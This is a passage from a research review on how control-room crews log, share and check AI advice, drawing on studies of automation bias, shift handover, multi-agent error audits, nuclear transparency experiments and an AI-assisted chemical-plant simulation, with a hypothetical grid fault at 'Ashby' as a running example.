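Keeping blocked attempts in the log is useful because repeated unsuitable attempts may reveal a fault that a list of completed actions would not show. Park and colleagues rely mainly on the procedure step, the check and the measured states. They treat the AI's stated reason as secondary evidence because it may not reflect how the model reached its choice.

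But the log can mark an action "accepted" even when it is wrong, because the software does not yet fully check whether the action makes sense at that point in the procedure. An unsuitable valve setting between 0 and 1 could pass, for example. An operator who read "accepted" as approval might check less carefully. The recorded state comes directly from the simulator, and the researchers say that delays and synchronisation need more work. In a real plant, delays or poor synchronisation could produce an error like the one at 14:02.

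### Matching operators' commands to the AI's advice

Park and colleagues' agent acts without a human decision, but a system proposed for CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, would advise operators and record both its advice and their responses. *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (2025), by Mermer, Muszyński and colleagues at Warsaw University of Technology, describes a language-model assistant for the people who run FIT, a detector that the ALICE experiment needs to collect physics data. The assistant would help them diagnose faults by drawing on approved procedures and records of past problems. It would show each passage it used with the document's identifier, version and timestamp, so an operator could notice that a procedure was out of date.

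The system would log every operator command and match it with the AI's recommendations. It would also record when a fault first appeared and when the operator took each later action, to compare diagnosis times with and without the AI. Operators would mark each suggestion as correct, partially correct or incorrect. At first, the assistant could only read data and give advice. Later, it might propose a few approved commands, which an operator would have to confirm.

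These records could be used to measure reliance in real work, but the planned measures would not be enough to detect over-reliance. Mermer and colleagues want the number of manual interventions per shift to fall, as a sign of lower workload, but it would also fall if operators stopped intervening when they should. The operators' ratings have a similar weakness, because an operator who accepts advice without noticing it is wrong will probably mark it as correct.

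A better measure would need someone to establish afterwards which recommendations were wrong. With three shifts a day and ten recommendations a shift, one operator's desk would produce about 5,500 recommendations in six months. If 1% were wrong, the log would contain about 55 wrong recommendations, enough to estimate roughly how often operators reject wrong advice. To check accepted advice, engineers could start from the observed result, though a wrong action may cause no visible harm. They would have to simulate what would have happened if operators had followed the rejected advice, using corrected data.

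Neither paper provides evidence that its log helps people catch more of an AI's errors. Park and colleagues leave experiments with human operators to future work, and Mermer and colleagues describe a planned pilot but report no results.

### Logging and oversight in EU law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 will require some control-room AI to keep logs. The requirement applies to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic or critical digital infrastructure, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Whether a tool that only recommends actions counts as a safety component may depend on its purpose. The European Commission has issued draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, according to Paul Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026).

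Three articles of the Act matter most for logs and oversight:

- **Article 12** requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works in use.
- **Article 14** requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system.
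- **Article 26** applies to organisations that use the system. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure (National Law Review, 2026), and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI built into other products (Leaseurope, *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, 2026).

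Article 12's logging duty mainly concerns the audit record and does not require operators to see the log while they work. The article lists specific log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as faces, so it does not explicitly require a grid tool to record the data version in each entry. A supplier could therefore meet Article 12 without showing the operator at Ashby that the 14:02 recommendation came from 13:40 data. Article 14 gives a stronger reason to display the data's timestamp, because an operator who doesn't know how old the data are may be unable to interpret the recommendation correctly.

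## Sharing the log and the display across a crew

On the afternoon of the Denholm fault, the crew at Ashby had all the information it needed to reject the split. But the operator weighing the advice might not know about the phone call, and the colleague who lowered the limit might not know that the AI's advice would put more power on the line. A shared log or display can put both facts in one place, but it can also lead each person to assume that someone else has already connected them.

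### What a crew has to coordinate

A crew with an AI adviser has to keep track of four things for every recommendation.

| What the crew needs to know | At Ashby | What happens if they don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Who has seen the advice | The operator has, but the colleague who took the call hasn't | The one person who could spot the error never looks at it |
| Who has decided | The operator accepted the split at 14:11 | The supervisor thinks the question is open and orders another remedy |
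| Who will act | The operator, or a colleague in the field | Two people give conflicting orders, or nobody opens the switch |
| Who will verify | Nobody has said | Each person assumes that another has checked the limits |

Good coordination seems to matter most when the situation is unusual. *Experiments performed in Halden simulators* (Bye, 2020) describes a study of nuclear crews at a research simulator in Norway. Raters scored each crew's "team cognition", which included how its members consulted and backed each other up. Crews with higher scores tended to diagnose a complex accident faster (r = −0.60 between score and diagnosis time), but in a textbook version of the accident the scores had almost no relation to diagnosis time (r = 0.01). Able crews may be good at both teamwork and diagnosis, so the correlation does not prove that teamwork sped up diagnosis.

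Designers of grid software have started to take crews into account. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, describe a control-room interface that would give the right information to the right person and track progress on each task. They point out that carrying out a plan means organising colleagues in the control room, in substations and at other companies, and that an operator can talk to only so many people at once. However, each of the three working patterns they propose involves one operator and the AI, and they do not explain how a second operator would learn what the first had agreed with the AI.

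### When a log entry takes the place of a conversation

Crews traditionally coordinate by speaking. One person gives an order, another repeats it, and the first confirms the repetition was correct. This takes a few seconds and shows that the message arrived, which a log entry does not do by itself.

A shared log can replace some of this talk without much loss. If the switch at Ashby sends its position to the log automatically, everyone can see that it opened at 14:13 without asking. A log can also support conversation. A supervisor who reads "rejected, data older than the Easton outage" knows what to ask the operator about, and both can point to the entry as they talk.

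The danger is that the log replaces conversation. Without a log, the operator might have called across the room, "I'm about to split Ashby, any objections?", and the colleague would have mentioned Denholm. With a log, the operator may feel that entering "accepted" has told everyone, but the colleague, busy with another line, may not read the entry for ten minutes. If the display has a box marked "verified", a tick in it may discourage further questions.

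A log could avoid some of this by recording who has opened a recommendation and naming the person who still has to confirm it. But the students looked at the right readings without taking them in, so opening an entry is weak evidence that someone understood it. When an action could overload a line, asking the person with the latest information out loud is probably still worth the interruption.

### A shared history in a board game

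After testing a timeline with people supervising drones, Stacey Scott studied timelines for groups. In *Usage of Interactive Event Timelines in Collaborative Digital Tabletops with Automation*, Chang, Scott and Hancock had groups use a large touchscreen table to play Pandemic, a board game in which players work together to stop diseases spreading across a map. Software drew the cards and placed the new infections, and players in an earlier study had often lost track of what it had done.

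The researchers therefore added a timeline of every action by the players and the software. An overview bar marked the most serious events, and players could scroll back through past turns. Touching an event replayed it on the map or showed its details beside the timeline.

In *Supporting Situation Awareness and Workspace Awareness in Co-located Collaborative Systems*, Chang (2016) compared groups that shared one timeline with groups in which each player had their own. Every group tried having the details appear on the common map and beside the timeline. The groups played parts of games under these conditions, answering questions that measured their situation awareness, and then played a full game in which they could rearrange the timelines as they liked.

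The groups' combined situation awareness was high on average with every design, but Chang concludes in her thesis that individual timelines supported it better than shared ones. Her conclusion is tentative because differences are hard to detect with a questionnaire when nearly everyone scores well. Every condition included some form of timeline, so the experiment also can't show how much a group gains from having one.

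Video recordings of the games show more about teamwork. Players used the timelines mostly to notice new changes and the overview to predict what might come next. They also treated the timelines as the correct account of what had happened, and referred to them when they disagreed about what had changed.

In the game, they were right to rely on the history, because the software that made the changes also wrote it. A control-room log is reliable for events that equipment records automatically, but it can leave out others, such as phone calls. If the colleague at Ashby remembered lowering the Denholm limit but the log had no entry for it, a crew used to settling disagreements by the log might decide that the colleague was mistaken.

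Chang reviews earlier research suggesting that shared and personal displays each have drawbacks. In a 2009 experiment by Wallace and colleagues, people who did a scheduling task on their own displays had more trouble coordinating than people who shared one, but made fewer errors. In a photo-labelling task studied by Morris and colleagues in 2006, people preferred their own controls, but groups produced more labels per picture with a shared set. A crew could have one common log with a personal view for each desk. Chang also found that players could not tell quickly enough from colours who had done what, so a log should probably give names.

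### Handing over to the next shift

Suppose the shift at Ashby changes at 14:00, ten minutes after the phone call. The colleague who took the call goes home, and the incoming operator knows about the lower limit only if someone mentions it during the handover or has written it in the log. Crew members on different shifts cannot easily ask each other later.

Failures of this kind have contributed to serious accidents. *Structured Approach to Shift Handover Improves Situation Awareness*, a white paper by Thompson and Plocher, links the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery to a start-up procedure that one shift had not properly logged. The paper describes an experiment at Engen Petroleum's refinery in Durban, South Africa. The ASM Consortium, an industry group, sponsored the experiment, and Engen and Honeywell carried it out with Nanyang University in Singapore. Thompson worked for Engen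 and Plocher for Honeywell, which sells the logbook software that the experiment tested.

The participants were 20 working console operators with 6 to 35 years of operations experience. In each trial, one operator dealt with a simulated power failure or steam leak, shut down the affected unit, filled in the log and handed over to a second operator. The second operator then had to understand the situation and restart the unit safely. Each of the ten pairs did this twice, swapping roles.

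One log was fairly free-form. The other included a checklist of categories, and the operator had to acknowledge each one even if there was nothing to report. A blank space could mean that nothing had happened or that the operator had forgotten to make an entry, but if the operator is careful, "no temporary limits" can only mean that there was nothing to report.

| | Change with the checklist log |
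|---|---|
| Quality of log entries, compared with entries written by experts | +18.6% |
| Accuracy and completeness of the second operator's account | +9% |
| Questions answered without asking colleagues | +8% |
| Time taken by the handover | +16% |

Handovers took only about a minute longer, which implies that they had previously taken six or seven minutes. Filling in the checklist log also took longer, but in normal work operators would spread this over the shift.

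These gains are plausible, but the experiment favoured the new log in two ways. The pairs always used it in the second trial of the day, after practising the exercise together in the first. The researchers alternated the two emergencies, but that does not remove the effect of practice. They also wrote each emergency to contain at least one event for every category on the checklist. Some other events served as distractions, but the test still fitted the checklist better than a real shift would. The white paper reports no significance tests, and with ten trials per log, a gain of 8 or 9% could be due to chance.

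The refinery later adopted the structured log, but it was much longer than the old one and operators had not fully accepted it as a handover tool. A structured log can only have headings for what its designers foresaw, and operators put too much information under "Other".

The experiment involved no AI. In a control room with an AI adviser, sensible categories might include recommendations awaiting a decision, advice that the outgoing operator rejected and why, and changes not yet in the AI's database. The last category would have prompted the colleague at Ashby to mention the Denholm limit before leaving.

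### One scientist and five AI agents

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a much more complete record, from a team of one scientist and five AI agents. In three sessions at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, lasting more than 50 active hours in total, the scientist used a powerful X-ray source to map films made of microscopic particles. One agent led the team and passed tasks to four specialist agents, which controlled the instrument, analysed the data, chose where to measure next, and prepared reports and images.

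The software kept every message between the scientist and the agents and among the agents themselves, along with timed records of the changes they made to files. Another AI system later searched this record for ideas, decisions, findings and corrections. It counted a correction when a message showed that an earlier claim or action was wrong. It then tried to trace who introduced the error, who first caught it and who reported fixing it. Each link counted only if at least two of three AI verifiers agreed it was real.

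| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections | 87 | 162 | 143 |
| Error introduced by the scientist | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Error introduced by the lead agent | 53 | 73 | 64 |
| Error introduced by a specialist agent | 24 | 64 | 57 |
| No message found that introduced the error | 5 | 16 | 15 |
| First caught by the scientist | 17 | 14 | 26 |
| First caught by the lead agent | 41 | 66 | 69 |
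| First caught by a specialist agent | 29 | 82 | 48 |

Luthra and colleagues report that 59–68% of corrections involved two or more participants. A correction qualifies if different participants introduced, caught or fixed the error, so the figure includes AI agents correcting each other as well as people and AI checking each other's work. Two or more AI agents took part in 40–55% of all corrections. By subtraction, corrections involving only the scientist and one agent made up 21%, 13% and 19% of all corrections in the three sessions.

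The scientist caught 3 of the 24 specialist-agent errors that somebody caught in the first session (12%), 8 of 64 in the second (12%) and 15 of 57 in the third (26%). These are not detection rates, because they leave out errors that nobody noticed. If another 57 specialist errors went unnoticed in the third session, the scientist caught 15 of 114, or 13%. The figures also count only whoever noticed each error first, and the scientist might have found some of the others a few minutes later.

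It is also hard to tell whether the scientist improved. Even if every error were an independent test, the rise from 8 of 64 to 15 of 57 would be only borderline statistically significant. The work had also changed, from setting up the system in the first session to more scientific questions later.

The kinds of errors the scientist caught are more useful for designing a display than how many. In the third session, the scientist had asked for measurements as little as 0.01 millimetres apart, and the lead agent had confirmed the setting. But the scientist noticed on a plot that the measurements still lay on a grid 0.05 millimetres apart. The agent that chose the measurements then corrected the program, which had not applied the setting properly. The agents often diagnosed faults from code and logs, while the scientist looked at the results and asked whether they made physical sense.

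The scientist also introduced 21 errors, and agents caught 19 of them. The scientist once gave a value that was wrong by a factor of ten, and the lead agent noticed it.

Luthra and colleagues tested how much the counts depended on the AI that made them. A person confirmed 18 of 21 randomly chosen chains from error to correction, and two AI models from another company confirmed 84% and 79% of all 392. When the researchers counted only chains that both models had confirmed, the share involving several participants was still 58–70%. These tests covered only corrections that the audit found, so they don't measure how many it missed.

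The three sessions involved one scientist, one instrument and one set of agents, so they are a detailed case study of a single team. They show that such a record is practical to keep and that a person can catch errors that agents have overlooked. Whether the record helped is unknown, because there was no comparison team without one and the audit took place after the experiments. A control room would also have to record speech, since much of what its crew says is never typed.

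### Several AI agents in the control room

If a control room gave its crew several AI agents, the volume of messages would become a problem. The X-ray team exchanged 1,551 messages in its third session. The messages totaled about 2.6 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and the scientist wrote less than 1% of that text. Nobody could have read all of it while running the experiment.

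In *Turn-Taking and Coordination in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems for Real-Time Applications*, Hildebrandt (2026) argues that free conversation is the wrong model for a team of operators and AI agents. He works at Norway's Institute for Energy Technology and uses a nuclear control room as his example. In his design, one agent watches alarms, another finds relevant procedures, another summarises the operators' discussion, and a reviewer challenges weak claims. A coordinator combines their findings, and none of the agents operates the plant.

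Human conversation has rules about who speaks next and what counts as an answer. Hildebrandt argues that language-model agents do not follow these rules reliably, partly because each agent works from a snapshot of the conversation. If an alarm sounds or an operator makes a decision while an agent is writing a reply, that information won't reach the agent unless the software interrupts it. Agents may also have different conversation histories. In one of his examples, agents discussing a procedure treat a pump as available when those discussing alarms have already established that it isn't, though each discussion makes sense by itself.

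The X-ray sessions offer a possible example of such differences. In the second session, the lead agent could hold less text in memory, and the software had to condense its history 21 times, compared with once or twice in the other sessions. Specialists caught 43 of the lead agent's 73 errors (59%), compared with 30% and 25% in the other sessions. Many of these errors were statements about the specialists' own programs. Luthra and colleagues suggest the smaller memory as a possible reason, but they did not test it.

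Hildebrandt's remedies start with turn-taking. The software can send a question to one agent instead of all of them, so that five agents don't answer at once or keep replying to each other. An agent that has nothing to add should record a "pass" and the reason. Otherwise the crew can't tell whether the alarm agent found no problem, classified the question as outside its role or stopped working.

He also wants every fact to be labelled with its source and time, including an agent's statement that a valve is closed. A statement taken from the operators' conversation should be marked as such, because speech recognition can mishear a name or miss the word "not". At Ashby, these labels would distinguish "Denholm limit 1,000, from the grid database" from "Denholm limit 800, from a phone call at 13:50, not yet confirmed".

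An operator returning from a break should be able to ask what has changed, what the agents disagree about, which information is out of date and what needs a human decision. A short decision log, a list of open questions and a button that pauses the agents while the operator reads would help the operator catch up. However, even a clear summary can leave out an important objection.

All this adds work, and Hildebrandt accepts that a single agent is usually easier to test and supervise for simple questions. He presents no experiment, but he proposes a demanding test. An operator joins the conversation after an absence and must identify the state of the plant, the unresolved issues and the evidence behind them. A system that failed this test would not be supporting its operators, even if its individual messages were good.

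Hildebrandt also warns of false consensus. At Ashby, five agents that read the same outdated database could all agree that the split was safe.

### How much a second checker can add

The same problem arises with people. Suppose that two operators check each recommendation and that each catches 40% of the errors alone. The share that at least one of them catches is:

1 − 0.6 × (chance that the second operator misses an error that the first has missed)

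If two operators each catch 40% of errors, the share they catch together depends on the chance that one misses an error the other has missed. If their misses are independent, that chance is 0.6, and together they catch 64%. If it is 0.8, they catch 52%. If they always miss the same errors, it is 1, and the pair catches 40%, no more than either would alone. Two operators who trained together, read the same screen and saw the same recommendation are unlikely to be fully independent.

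Sharing a task may also make each person less careful. Psychologists call this tendency social loafing, and Skitka describes it in *Automation*, a report for NASA. In a 1989 study by Harkins and Szymanski, people who watched for brief flashes in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people who watched alone. If two independent checkers each relaxed until they caught 23% of errors, the pair would catch about 41%, almost the same as one careful person.

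A second checker can also block good advice. Suppose each operator wrongly rejects 5% of correct recommendations, and one objection stops an action. With 10,000 recommendations, 1% of them wrong, an independent second checker would catch 24 more errors but block about 470 more good actions. The pair would still tell right advice from wrong better than one person (a d′ of about 1.65 against 1.39), so the extra catches would not come from caution alone. An objection could also start a discussion instead of stopping the action, which would take some time but resolve many of the false alarms.

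### Pairs who followed the same wrong advice

*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000) tested whether a second person reduces these mistakes. Skitka's NASA report describes the experiment in detail. Of the 144 students who took part, 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. They flew four simulated flights, in which they followed a moving target, watched gauges and reported when the aircraft passed points on a map.

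An automated aid announced events and gave participants instructions. It failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions, such as reporting that a gauge was in the red zone when it wasn't. Participants knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. In each pair, the pilot controlled the aircraft and pressed the buttons. The co-pilot shared responsibility for monitoring but also had to solve multiplication problems, which simulated a real co-pilot's other duties.

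On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Having a second person did not significantly change either number.

The experiment was large enough to rule out a benefit as large as independent checking would bring. If one person follows 54% of wrong instructions, two people checking independently would both miss the error only 29% of the time, and the average number of wrong instructions followed, out of six, would fall from 3.25 to about 1.8. With 48 crews of each kind, a difference of that size would almost certainly have shown up. A smaller benefit, such as half an instruction fewer, could have gone unnoticed.

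Several features of the task made independence unlikely. Both people saw the same instruction at the same time, and the co-pilot was busy with arithmetic and could speak up but not act. Control-room colleagues often have other work too, but they are trained, and some have information that the others lack. In a parallel NASA simulation, two-person crews of professional pilots still made these errors. No pilots flew alone in that simulation, so it could not show whether the second pilot had helped.

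Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction also made no significant difference, nor did training that told participants they must verify. Participants whose training explained the two kinds of error followed fewer wrong instructions, averaging 2.59 of the six compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. They still followed 43% of the wrong instructions, and the training did not help them notice events that the aid had missed.

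### An adviser who joined the crew

Nuclear plants have tried to create an independent view by giving one person, the shift technical adviser, the job of standing back from the crew's work and advising on the situation as a whole. According to Bye, a simulator study with Swedish operators found that an adviser helped in some circumstances but did not improve the crew's performance in general.

Bye offers a plausible explanation: the advisers were meant to be independent, but they worked as members of the team and shift supervisors gave them tasks. The researchers also observed that an adviser had a better overview when watching the crew by video from another room, without talking to them. In 2020, Bye's group was about to test this observation in an experiment, and his slides give no figures for it.

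The crew at Ashby could easily draw an adviser into its work in the same way. When the overload appears, the supervisor has to relieve a line within half an hour and has an extra person in the room. Asking the adviser to phone the field crew is sensible at that moment, but it leaves nobody free to keep an overview.

Putting the adviser in another room has a drawback too, because they would not overhear the phone call about the damaged joint and would depend on the log to learn of it. As a compromise, the adviser could see every entry about equipment and limits as it arrived, but form a view before seeing the AI's recommendation or the operator's decision. At Ashby, this might take two of the operator's remaining minutes.

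## What trained operators do in realistic simulators

Most of the experiments on catching wrong advice used students or members of the public working on one invented task. Trained operators know their systems better, but they also have to divide their attention between a recommendation, alarms, written procedures and colleagues who need an answer. Realistic simulators can combine these influences, especially when trained crews use them.

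### Where students can stand in for operators

Students can perform a task about as well as operators while understanding less of what is happening. For a dissertation, Ulrich compared the two groups on Rancor, a simplified simulation of a nuclear plant. They performed about equally well, except that operators did noticeably worse in the first trial, probably because habits from a real plant interfered. Operators had better situation awareness.

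For AI advice, the difference in understanding may matter more than the similar performance. An operator who follows a good recommendation without understanding the plant gets the same result as one who understands it fully. When the recommendation is wrong, only the operator who understands the plant can check the advice against their own knowledge.

The NRC, which regulates nuclear power in the United States, ran three large experiments in which novices carried out common control-room tasks. It then ran a fourth with formerly licensed operators in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a complete control room and the plant's behaviour. To make the experiments comparable, the NRC had a formerly licensed operator from the research team act as senior reactor operator, the person who directs the crew. This removed differences in leadership that might have hidden the effect of a display, but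 those differences are also part of why real crews respond differently to advice.

### Nuclear crews and visible automation

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator. Showing crews what the automation was doing seemed to help when the automation controlled individual components, but not when it carried out whole procedures.

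The first two concerned automation of single pieces of equipment, such as a controller that holds a water level steady or an interlock that blocks an action until conditions are safe. Such devices can affect the plant without the crew noticing. A crew might see a valve stay shut and not realise that an interlock is holding it there. Displays that made this automation visible appeared to improve performance, as expected.

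In the third experiment, software took control of the plant and carried out procedure steps, while dedicated displays showed what this automated "agent" was doing. The improvements did not reappear. Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that transparency can offset the harm done by hidden component automation, but that designers should be careful about assuming it will do the same for agents.

The third experiment differed from the others in both the size of the automated job and the way the displays presented it, so the comparison cannot show which difference removed the benefit. Perhaps a crew can easily connect a note about one valve with that valve, whereas a separate agent display is one more thing to read and relate to the plant. At Ashby, the first approach might put "AI assumes a limit of 1,000" beside the Denholm line on the grid diagram. The second would put the same fact in a panel about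 the AI, where an operator watching the lines might never see it.

An AI adviser is more like the agent in the third experiment than like an interlock, because it proposes a whole course of action. But the agent acted by itself, without the crews deciding whether to accept each recommendation. The three experiments therefore do not show how often operators correctly reject wrong advice, or whether more transparency would help them catch it.

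### Too much to see, or too little

One reason showing more can fail may be that it overloads operators and distracts them from their main tasks. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) suggest this in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, a later Idaho report for the US Department of Energy's programme on extending the life of nuclear plants. As evidence, they refer to a 2009 experiment in the Halden simulator and cite their paper on the three experiments. They probably mean the third, since the first two found benefits. The report reviews earlier research and does not reanalyse the crews' data, so overload remains a possible explanation of the third result that has not been tested separately.

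Skraaning and colleagues also point out that "transparent" has two opposite meanings. Human-factors researchers use it for automation whose workings people can see. In other fields, such as the remote control of machines, it describes technology so smooth that people forget it is there.

The report's main example of the second kind of system going wrong is the Boeing 737 MAX. Software called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated too steep a climb. Boeing treated it as a fail-safe function that pilots would never need to deal with, and left it out of the flight manual. When faulty sensors triggered it on two flights, the pilots tried to counteract a system they could not understand, and both aircraft crashed. Yet electronic stability control in cars also works silently, and the report credits it with saving thousands of lives. Designers have difficulty knowing in advance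 which kind of system they are designing.

As a compromise, the report proposes giving operators a simplified account that lets them justify the automation's decisions without following its inner workings. This may be the best option for an AI that searches thousands of switching actions. But a simplified account has to leave things out, and at Ashby it would be useful only if it included the Denholm limit.

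Skraaning and colleagues are also sceptical of the SAT model, the three-level scheme behind many transparency displays. Designers have put the same kind of information on different levels, even within one research laboratory, so two displays labelled "level 2" may not contain the same things. In studies of these displays, performance and trust sometimes improved as the model predicts, but situation awareness improved little or not at all. Skraaning and colleagues consider this evidence, nearly all of it from military tasks, too weak to guide the design of nuclear displays. They think each design still has to be tested with people in realistic conditions.

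### When more automation went with better awareness

Researchers usually expect operators to lose track of a plant as automation takes over more of the work. The "lumberjack effect", named after the saying that taller trees fall harder, extends this idea to failures. More automation improves performance and reduces workload while the automation works, but makes performance worse when it fails, because operators have lost situation awareness.

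Licensed nuclear operators showed the opposite pattern, with situation awareness rising as the automation did more. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, describe the experiment, which used a full-scope simulator, complex scenarios and four levels of procedure automation. The effect on situation awareness was large, with a partial eta-squared of 0.30, meaning that the level of automation accounted for 30% of the variation left after setting aside other known sources. Performance and workload did not change reliably.

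Operators who no longer had to carry out each step may have had more attention left for the plant. This benefit is plausible for an experienced crew that already knows what each step is for, but the result does not establish it. A student, though, might stop learning how the plant works once the software takes over the steps.

Jamieson and Skraaning use the experiment to criticise a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which combined 18 studies and supported the usual prediction. Only four of the 18 studies used people who were not students, and in one of those four, military personnel did a task outside their expertise. Routine performance was better with more automation in one of the four, worse in another and not reliably different in the other two. Three of the four measured situation awareness, and none found an effect on it. The prediction may therefore fit tasks that students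 can learn in a few hours better than it fits control-room work, though four studies are limited evidence.

Automation may not fit on a single scale from less to more. Several airlines ranked flight-deck automation in rigid levels, then abandoned those policies because pilots can combine functions such as the autopilot and automatic throttle in many ways. An AI adviser that detects problems by itself but leaves the choice of action to the operator would be similarly hard to rank.

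In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues accept that the nuclear experiment found no effect of the degree of automation (DOA) on performance, but argue that its simulation, measures and results were not suited to testing the lumberjack effect. Onnasch also led the disputed meta-analysis, so both sides are defending their own research.

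The dispute is largely about what happens when automation fails. Jamieson and Skraaning's comparison of their results with the older studies has entries for the nuclear experiment on routine performance, workload and situation awareness, but none on performance after operators return to manual control. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) set out to test the predictions for both routine work and failures, but Wickens and colleagues reject this test.

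For an adviser like the one at Ashby, the part of the prediction about failure matters more, because a crew could follow an automated procedure closely, understand every step, and still not know that one of the limits it was based on was out of date.

### A chemical plant with four kinds of support

An experiment in a simulated formaldehyde plant comes closer to the Ashby situation, because the AI recommended actions and people carried them out. The 92 participants were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, with a few staff, and none were trained operators. Their average age was 25. They had an hour of training and then an hour to deal with three faults.

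Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, compared four groups of 23, each with one more kind of support than the last:

| Group | Alarms | Procedures | AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not prioritised | On paper | No |
| 2 | Prioritised | On paper | No |
| 3 | Prioritised | On screen | No |
| 4 | Prioritised | On screen | Yes |

The AI combined a probabilistic model of the plant with a component that had learned control settings by trial and error. It displayed the likely fault, its consequences and a short list of steps. As a safeguard, the steps included an exact setting for a valve or pump only if that setting fell within the range identified as suitable by the probabilistic model.

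In the first scenario, an automatic pressure controller failed and participants had to adjust the flow of nitrogen into a tank by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed, and they had to switch to a slow-starting backup while limiting the fall in pressure. In the third, a cooling fault threatened to overheat the reactor and set off a flood of alarms. Participants had to keep the reactor safe for 18 minutes while a field operator dealt with the cause.

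The following table compares the AI group with the group that had everything except the AI, using data from 21 people in each.

| With AI advice | Pressure controller | Nitrogen supply | Reactor cooling, alarm flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| First control action | Faster | Faster | No reliable difference |
| Recovery from the fault | Faster | Faster | Not measured |
| Number of alarms | Fewer | Fewer | No reliable difference |
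| Severity of the outcome | No reliable difference | Better | No reliable difference |
| Share of people who failed | No reliable difference | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |

The AI clearly helped people act sooner in the two simpler scenarios. In the alarm flood, when an overloaded operator most needs help, the only reliable difference was that people with the AI acknowledged more alarms.

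Part of the gain in speed may have come from an earlier warning. The researchers timed everyone from the start of the fault, and the AI could announce a fault before the first alarm, while the other groups had to wait for the alarm. A display that showed only "nitrogen flow is abnormally low" might have saved some of the same time. Separating the effect of the warning from that of the advice would take a fifth group that got the early warning but no advice.

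Prioritising the alarms seems to have helped more in the hardest scenario, where it was the only one of the three additions that reliably reduced the share of people who failed (p = 0.034). People with prioritised alarms also had longer "response times" in this scenario. The paper defines response time as how long a person kept the reactor under control, so longer was better, although its discussion treats the longer times as a drawback.

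The three comparisons involved nearly 100 statistical tests, so about five would appear significant by chance even if none of the supports had any effect. A single result at p = 0.034 is therefore fairly weak evidence. The evidence that the AI affected reaction and recovery times is much stronger, since those p-values round to zero.

### Counting the plant experiment once

Several papers analyse this experiment, with different groups, titles and numbers of participants.

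*Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes what the researchers saw people do. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) compares the AI group with the on-screen procedures group and adds eye tracking, heart rate and questionnaire data.

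| Paper | People | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Amazu and colleagues, 2024 | 92 | Observed errors and use of the AI |
| Abbas and colleagues, 2024 | 47 | The AI group and the on-screen procedures group |
| Amazu and colleagues, 2025 | 87 | Actions and outcomes in all four groups |

The papers draw on the same people, so a reviewer who added up their totals would report 226 participants in three studies instead of 92 in one. For the same reason, their agreement about faster responses is not a replication. The totals vary partly because the analyses left some people out, but not all the figures are consistent. Abbas and colleagues report a total of 47 but group sizes of 23 and 25, which add up to 48.

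### Faster responses, less awareness?

The AI group may have understood the plant less well. Abbas and colleagues write in their abstract that situation awareness increased with the AI, but in their results section they report lower scores for the AI group on both measures and describe its awareness as lower. The measures were a questionnaire after each scenario and questions during it about what was happening, what the person intended to do and what would follow. The difference between the groups was statistically significant only for the questions asked during the scenario.

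The two groups took different awareness tests. According to Amazu and colleagues' 2024 paper, people without the AI answered questions about the alarms, such as which one to verify first, while people with the AI answered questions about what its suggestion concerned and whether it was clear. The AI group could also get the first question in the second minute, when they had had less time to understand the fault, whereas many others answered theirs at around the sixth, eighth and twelfth minutes. A fall in awareness would still make sense, because someone who searches a full procedure learns more about a fault than someone who receives three steps.

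The evidence on workload is also mixed. The AI group gave lower average ratings, but the difference was statistically significant for frustration and not for overall workload.

Situation awareness rose with automation among licensed nuclear operators but may have fallen with advice among these students. The difference could come from expertise, the kind of automation or how the researchers measured awareness. No experiment described here varied these separately.

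### How the advice competed with procedures and alarms

Many people in the AI group preferred the on-screen procedures to the AI's suggestions, and some turned to the AI only when they realised they had no time for the full procedure. Several did not notice a suggestion at first. Others skipped an essential step in the AI's instructions and failed to solve the problem.

Some participants had trouble when they tried to follow both the AI and the procedure. The AI gave a shortened version of the procedure, adapted to the state of the plant, and to these participants the two seemed to conflict. They became confused, performed worse and stopped using the AI. The advice was sound, so this was under-reliance caused by the display. A display could reduce it by linking each of the AI's steps to the matching line in the procedure and showing why the AI left out the other steps.

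Alarms also influenced participants more than a colleague's instructions did. In the third scenario, a supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm alone, and none of them did. A line of text in an AI panel seems unlikely to keep people's attention on one alarm any better than that direct order did.

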